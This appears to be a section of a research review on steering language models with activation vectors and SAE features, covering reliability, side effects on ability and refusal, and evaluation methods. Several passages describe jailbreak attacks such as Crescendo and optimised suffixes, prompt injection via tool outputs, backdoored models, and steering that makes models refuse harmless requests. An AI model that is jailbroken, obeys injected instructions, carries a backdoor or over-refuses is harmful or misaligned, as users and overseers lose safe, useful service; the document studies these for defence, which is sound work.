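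Two vectors with a low cosine similarity can have the same effect when later layers ignore part of each vector. For example, if only the first of three dimensions affects the output, then (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) steer identically, although their cosine similarity is 0.1. An experimenter therefore may not be able to adjust the effects of two vectors separately, even if their cosine similarity is low.

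A vector can steer towards a concept without containing the SAE feature named after that concept. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla broke down steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma 2 2B into SAE features. The matching feature was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, which was not significantly better than chance.

### The same vector on different inputs

Even at a fixed strength, a vector that works on one prompt may fail on another. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found that the effects of contrastive activation addition varied widely between inputs and often weakened when the prompts differed from those used to build the vector. How well a behaviour could be steered depended more on the dataset than on the model.

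Later work looked for properties of the data that predict success. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that steering works better when the activation differences from individual training pairs point in similar directions. Suppose there are 100 differences of length 1, and the average cosine between two of them is c. The average cosine between a single difference and the steering vector is then

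√((1 + 99c)/100)

For c = 0.5, this is 0.71, so the vector represents most pairs fairly well. For c = 0.04, it is 0.22, and the vector points in a direction few pairs share. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) tested this kind of alignment along with other measures of how well the positive and negative activations separate. Simple measures correlated with steering success across model families, even after the analysis controlled for the main confounders.

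Such measures can help an experimenter decide which behaviours to steer, but they don't show which inputs will respond. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a geometric explanation in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*. For each input, they consider the ideal edit, which would move the activation to one that expresses the concept fluently. A steering vector averaged over many texts has a part along this edit and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part can help or hinder, depending on whether it favours the target concept or competing ones.

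Suppose the ideal edits for two inputs are (3, 1) and (3, −1), and the steering vector is their average, (3, 0). Its cosine similarity with each is 0.95. On the second axis, it is 1 below the first ideal edit and 1 above the second. If a higher value on that axis favours the concept, the vector can succeed on the second input and fail on the first, despite being equally close to both ideal edits.

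Gao and colleagues tested their account on 100 concepts and several models. They argue that an experimenter can use activation differences to estimate the size of the perpendicular part, but cannot tell from them whether it will help. The experimenter can therefore use these differences to predict the overall trend, but not the result for a single input. To find that result, the experimenter can steer the model on that input and read the answer.

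The effect of steering depends on the type of task as well as the individual prompt. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) applied the same vectors at the same strength while four models either answered questionnaires about risk or performed risk-taking tasks. Largely separate directions controlled the models' self-reports and their behaviour across nine ways of building the vectors. A coefficient tuned on questionnaire answers may therefore have little effect on the behaviour the questionnaire is meant to measure.

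## Side effects on abilities and safety behaviour

Steering can have off-target effects, which are changes in behaviour that the experimenter didn't intend. These are easy to miss because an experiment that measures only refusals won't detect a decline in arithmetic. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) measured both refusals and abilities in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. They amplified refusal features to try to make two models safer. The models refused dangerous requests more often, but did worse on school maths and general knowledge.

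### Finding refusal features from one prompt

Most of the experiments used Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model with extensive safety training. O'Brien and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream after layer 6. When they asked the model how to make a Molotov cocktail, it refused. They then listed the 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of the refusal.

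They then tested each of the 52 candidate features by steering, clamping one at a time to 12 and giving the model 250 prompts from Wild Guard, a collection of safe and unsafe requests, some disguised as role play or hypothetical scenarios. Only 13 features raised refusals of unsafe prompts above the unsteered rate of 57.5%, and four of those raised them by about half a percentage point. Activity during a refusal was therefore a poor predictor of whether a feature could cause one.

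Steering with the top feature, 22373, raised refusals of unsafe prompts to 97%, but it also raised refusals of safe prompts from about 6% to 65%. With the runner-up, 20528, the model refused 84% of unsafe prompts and 18% of safe ones. The gap between the two rates was about 52 percentage points without steering. Feature 20528 widened it to 66 points, while feature 22373 narrowed it to 32, making the model worse at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. O'Brien and colleagues used feature 22373 for their main experiments because they ranked candidates only by refusals of unsafe prompts.

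### What the extra refusals cost

The table shows results for Phi-3 Mini as percentages. The refusal columns use Wild Guard, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

| Phi-3 Mini | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3 | 6.0 | 68.8 | 65.0 | 82.5 |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 69.5 | 18.1 | 68.0 | 67.2 | 83.5 |
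| Feature 22373 at 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 58.6 | 60.1 | 70.0 |
| Feature 22373 at 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 53.8 | 35.6 |
| Feature 20528 at 12 | 79.1 | 19.5 | 57.5 | 55.2 | 76.9 |
| Both features at 12 | 98.8 | 90.3 | 26.0 | 53.2 | 8.3 |

With both features set to 12, the MMLU score is close to the 25% that guessing would give. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the model's benchmark answers, so refusals don't explain the low score. With feature 22373 set to 12, the model chose option C on MMLU far more often than any other letter. One maths question asked how many units were empty in a building with 15 floors of 8 units, three quarters of them occupied. The building has 120 units, so 30 are empty, but the steered model answered 270.

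Steering also helped against Crescendo, an attack in which another language model starts with innocent questions and works towards a harmful request over up to ten turns. The attack's average success rate fell from 55.9% to 42.7% with feature 22373 at 10 and to 32.6% at 12. These figures are less reliable than the single-turn results, because O'Brien and colleagues report conflicting success rates for prompting with a safety instruction, 29.4% in the main comparison and 71.2% in an appendix. The single-turn scores are identical in both places. They attribute the discrepancy to the difficulty of using a language model as the judge.

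The clamp strength needed for defence depended on the attack. One type of attack appends an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. Clamping both features to 4 cut its success rate from 53.8% to 13.0%, while MMLU fell by 3 points and GSM8K rose by 2. But the strings had been optimised without steering, so an attacker who optimised them against the steered model might do better. Another attack repeatedly rewrites the request in ordinary language. Clamping feature 22373 to 4 cut its success rate only from 91% to 87%. Reducing it to 10% took a clamp of 12, which caused all the damage shown above.

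O'Brien and colleagues repeated the selection procedure on Llama 3.1 8B, which has different natural activation levels and needed much lower clamps.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 59.8 | 3.1 | 68.0 | 68.7 | 78.9 |
| Feature 28305 at 1 | 67.5 | 5.4 | 66.8 | 69.4 | 83.9 |
| Feature 28305 at 2 | 76.5 | 8.5 | 63.4 | 67.3 | 76.6 |
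| Feature 28305 at 2.5 | 80.0 | 11.9 | 59.1 | 64.6 | 60.7 |
| Feature 28305 at 3 | 82.2 | 16.2 | 53.1 | 60.3 | 7.1 |
| Feature 22992 at 2.5 | 76.5 | 7.9 | 62.0 | 52.8 | 38.9 |
| Feature 22992 at 4 | 88.3 | 31.0 | 27.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Mild steering was a reasonable bargain. At a clamp of 1, feature 28305 added nearly 8 points to refusals of unsafe prompts for about 1 point of MMLU. Between 2.5 and 3, it added 2 points to refusals and took 54 off GSM8K. (The paper's main table also gives a refusal rate of 60.65% for safe XSTest prompts at 2.5. This looks like a copying error, because it equals the GSM8K score to two decimal places and the appendix gives 8.00%.)

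### Why harmless questions suffer

The SAE's reconstruction error does not explain the loss of ability under steering. When O'Brien and colleagues ran Phi-3 Mini with the SAE's reconstruction but no steering, its MMLU score fell by only 2.3 points and its GSM8K score rose by 3.2.

They suggest in their abstract that refusal features may be entangled with general ability. If so, it would be hard to make a model refuse more without also making it reason worse. Their control experiment is evidence against a link specific to refusal, because amplifying a feature for Western philosophy lowered benchmark scores at least as much in some cases as amplifying the refusal feature did. With the philosophy feature amplified, the model attributed the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles to "the artist and philosopher Alan Turing" and answered a question about cancelling a phone contract with Kant's theory of the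 self. The control is imperfect because the philosophy feature came from the same list of 52 features that were active during a refusal.

The Llama results provide a better test, although O'Brien and colleagues don't use them this way. Feature 28305 at 2 and feature 22992 at 2.5 produced the same refusal rate on unsafe prompts, 76.53%, and similar rates on safe ones. Yet the GSM8K score fell by 2 points with feature 28305 and by 40 with feature 22992. If refusing more inevitably reduced the model's reasoning ability, the losses should have been similar. An individual refusal feature may still share a direction with something the model needs for arithmetic, but in that case using a different feature can avoid much of the damage.

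Another possibility is that the edit pushes activations outside the range that later layers can handle. This fits the way damage accelerates as the clamp increases. In Phi-3 Mini, raising the clamp on feature 22373 from 10 to 12 increased the drop in MMLU score from 10 points to 33. But Hewitt's experiments with strength show that a sudden change in behaviour can have other causes. The size of the edit also can't be the whole explanation. Features 20528 and 22373 both had a clamp of 12 and decoder directions of the same length, so the two edits were about equally large wherever the features were otherwise inactive. Yet GSM8K fell by 6 points with one and by 47 with the other. The experiment didn't include random directions of the same length, which would be needed to measure how much size contributes.

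The damage may also come from steering tokens that don't need it. The clamp holds the refusal feature at a high value throughout the text, while a natural refusal activates it on only some tokens. The GSM8K prompts had eight worked examples and the MMLU prompts had five, so steering could disrupt how the model processed the examples as well as how it generated the answer.

*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) provides some support for this with a defence that steers only part of the text. To stop AI agents from obeying instructions hidden in web pages and files, it subtracts a direction from the residual stream only at tokens that a tool has returned. In five models with 8 to 106 billion parameters, the attacks' success rate fell from 21–100% to 0–17%. The agents kept 93–100% of their performance on ordinary tasks but lost more on some tasks that required reasoning about the steered text, as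 would be expected if editing a token makes it harder to use. However, Russinovich kept only directions that passed tests for preserved ability, so the small losses on ordinary tasks may be due as much to the choice of direction as to the choice of tokens. The directions also didn't come from an SAE.

### Steering only when there is a reason to

If constant steering causes the harm, conditional steering should reduce it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with a classifier that labels each prompt safe or unsafe. They left the model unsteered on safe prompts and set feature 22373 to 12 on unsafe ones.

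| Phi-3 Mini | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3 | 6.0 | 68.8 | 65.0 | 82.5 |
| Always steered | 96.0 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 53.8 | 35.6 |
| Steered if classified as unsafe | 85.9 | 9.1 | 66.2 | 65.7 | 84.7 |

Conditional steering kept nearly three quarters of the gain in refusals and avoided almost all of the damage. It did so by leaving most harmless prompts unsteered, but any that the classifier wrongly flags still get the full clamp. The classifier and Wild Guard also come from the same developers, so the classifier may do worse on other kinds of prompt. An attacker who can fool it avoids the steering.

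The experiment lacks an obvious baseline, which is to return a stock refusal whenever a classifier flags a prompt. This would also refuse any flagged prompts that the steered model still answered. Conditional steering would be more useful than this baseline if it let the model answer the harmless prompts among those flagged, or if it helped with borderline cases, as O'Brien and colleagues propose. They didn't test either possibility.

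Making the edit depend on the feature's activity did not prevent side effects. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the encoder's value for feature 22373 by a fixed factor instead of clamping it, hoping to leave unrelated text unaffected. A factor of 100 left benchmark scores nearly unchanged but raised refusals of safe XSTest prompts from 21.6% to 32.8%. The MMLU score fell to 43.7% at a factor of 250 and to 1.8% at 500. The encoder evidently gave the feature a small value even on exam questions, and a large enough factor turned that value into a large edit.

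### Predicting side effects before steering

Since two features can produce the same refusal rate at very different costs, it would help to know in advance which one will do less damage. In June 2026, Duan tested whether side effects can be predicted from statistics that require no steering. For 300 features in each of four models, Duan added the decoder direction at the last token of short Wikipedia extracts, including some on which the feature was strongly active and some on which it was nearly or completely silent, and measured two things:

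- Stability is how consistently the feature changes the model's next-token prediction. For each extract, Duan computed the cosine between the change in logits and the average change over all extracts, then averaged these cosines. A feature that promotes the same words everywhere scores close to 1.
- Collateral is how much else the edit disturbs. Duan counted the features in a later layer's SAE whose activations changed by more than 0.05. For some comparisons, Duan also divided this count by the size of the change in logits, so that a feature wouldn't look worse just for having a stronger effect.

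The predictors included how crowded a feature's decoder direction is, how often the feature is active with others, and its direct-logit footprint (the overall size of its direct effect on the logits). Duan combined these in a linear regression and tested it on held-out features. The table gives rank correlations between predicted and measured side effects, using the undivided count for collateral.

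| Model | Stability | Collateral | Strongest single predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.55 | 0.56 | Crowding, for collateral (0.47) |
| Pythia 70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | Direct-logit footprint, for collateral (0.39) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.40 | 0.38 | Length of the encoder vector, for stability (0.35) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.63 | Direct-logit footprint, for collateral (0.46) |

A feature's firing frequency by itself barely predicted the same two measures. In the three smaller models, the correlations ranged from −0.05 to 0.14.

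The correlations for collateral effects probably overstate how well the method identifies features that cause side effects, because a larger steering vector disrupts the model's behaviour more broadly. Llama's decoder directions vary in length, and the longer ones tended to have larger effects (a correlation of 0.73).

A second experiment dealt with this by dividing collateral by effect size. Duan predicted which unseen features would be clean (stable, with little collateral) and which would be messy, matched the two groups on expected effect size, and steered with both on new text.

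| Model | Stability, clean | Stability, messy | Collateral per unit of effect, clean | Collateral per unit of effect, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.433 | 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.209 | 0.281 |

In Llama, the predicted-clean features caused 26% less collateral than the messy ones but were no more stable. In Pythia, they were clearly more stable, but collateral did not differ significantly. GPT-2 was the only model in which they were better on both measures. In Gemma, they caused just 4% less collateral and were slightly less stable. With a Llama dictionary four times as large, the benefit of screening was less reliable and appeared in stability instead of collateral.

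An experimenter therefore can't apply a rule such as "avoid crowded features" from one model to another. They would have to steer the new model with a few hundred features, measure the side effects, and fit a new regression to predict the side effects of the remaining features. This might be worthwhile for someone who plans to use the same dictionary many times.

The edits were also small. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used coefficients in the hundreds to change Gemma's answers, and side effects at a coefficient of 1 may not predict side effects at that strength. When Duan doubled the coefficient in GPT-2, the clean features kept their advantage in stability, but their advantage in collateral shrank. Duan measured collateral as disturbed SAE features and did not test for the effects that matter to someone using the model, such as lower exam scores or changes in refusals.

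### How a test can miss the damage

*Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tried to use steering to switch off backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in the prompt. The experiments used 16 backdoored models of up to 8 billion parameters. One candidate direction came from a probe built on six questions that Anthropic had used to detect backdoored models, but steering with it worked no better than steering with random directions. A direction built from the trigger did better, but someone checking a downloaded model wouldn't know the trigger. No single edit switched off the backdoor throughout a family of models without breaking them.

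The random directions were essential to this result because steering strongly enough in almost any direction can interfere with a model's response to a trigger. Without them, a drop in backdoor behaviour could have been mistaken for evidence that the probe had found the backdoor.

Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers. This can happen when a test compares only the probabilities of the four answer letters, as many do. Suppose steering leaves the correct letter with a probability of 0.3% and the other three with 0.1% each, while over 99% goes to a meaningless word. The test marks the answer correct, although the model would almost never write it. O'Brien and colleagues instead read the letter from what the model wrote, which is how Llama's MMLU score could fall to 3.7% with feature 22992 at 6, far below the 25%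 expected from guessing.

Answer length matters too, because a longer answer gives the model more chances to go wrong. If a maths solution has eight steps and the model gets each one right 97% of the time, it solves 78% of problems, assuming errors are independent and it never recovers from one. If steering lowers the rate to 75% per step, the model solves only 10%. The same steering would lower the score by 22 points on a test with one-step answers and by 68 points on the maths test. With feature 28305 at 3, Llama lost 8 points on TruthfulQA, 15 on MMLU and 72 on GSM8K, so the edit would have seemed fairly safe to someone who ran only TruthfulQA.

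Safety scores can also hide damage. With feature 22992 set to 6, Llama refused 91% of unsafe prompts but scored zero on TruthfulQA, so it was no longer giving usable answers even to simple questions. The classifier may have counted some nonsense responses as refusals.

### What a fair test should measure

The easiest improvement is to read the steered model's free-form answers to ordinary requests, which reveal repetition, failures to follow instructions and unrelated topics that a letter score can't. These answers should be generated by steering at the same layer and tokens, and with the same coefficient, that the experimenter intends to use.

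The test also needs tasks unrelated to the target, including at least one that takes several written steps. With only 100 questions per run, a real loss of 5 points would usually go unnoticed, because the difference between two independent runs of a model that gets about 70% right has a standard error of 6.5 points. Giving the steered and unsteered models the same questions reduces this noise. It also makes it possible to count how many answers change from right to wrong and from wrong to right, as Cho and colleagues did for CorrSteer.

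Safety behaviour should be tested even when the steering target is unrelated to safety, because steering towards harmless concepts can weaken a model's refusals, according to experiments in *The Rogue Scalpel*. Refusals of dangerous and harmless requests should be scored separately, because a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on the dangerous ones.

Finally, the experimenter should repeat these measurements with several random directions of the same length, added at the same layer and tokens. If the random directions do as much damage as the chosen feature, the damage probably comes from the size of the edit, and a lower coefficient may help. If the feature does more damage, another feature may be a better choice. To compare two features, the experimenter should first adjust their strengths until both produce the same amount of the wanted behaviour. At a clamp of 2.5, Llama's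 two refusal features differed by 22 points on GSM8K, but at equal refusal rates they differed by 38 points.
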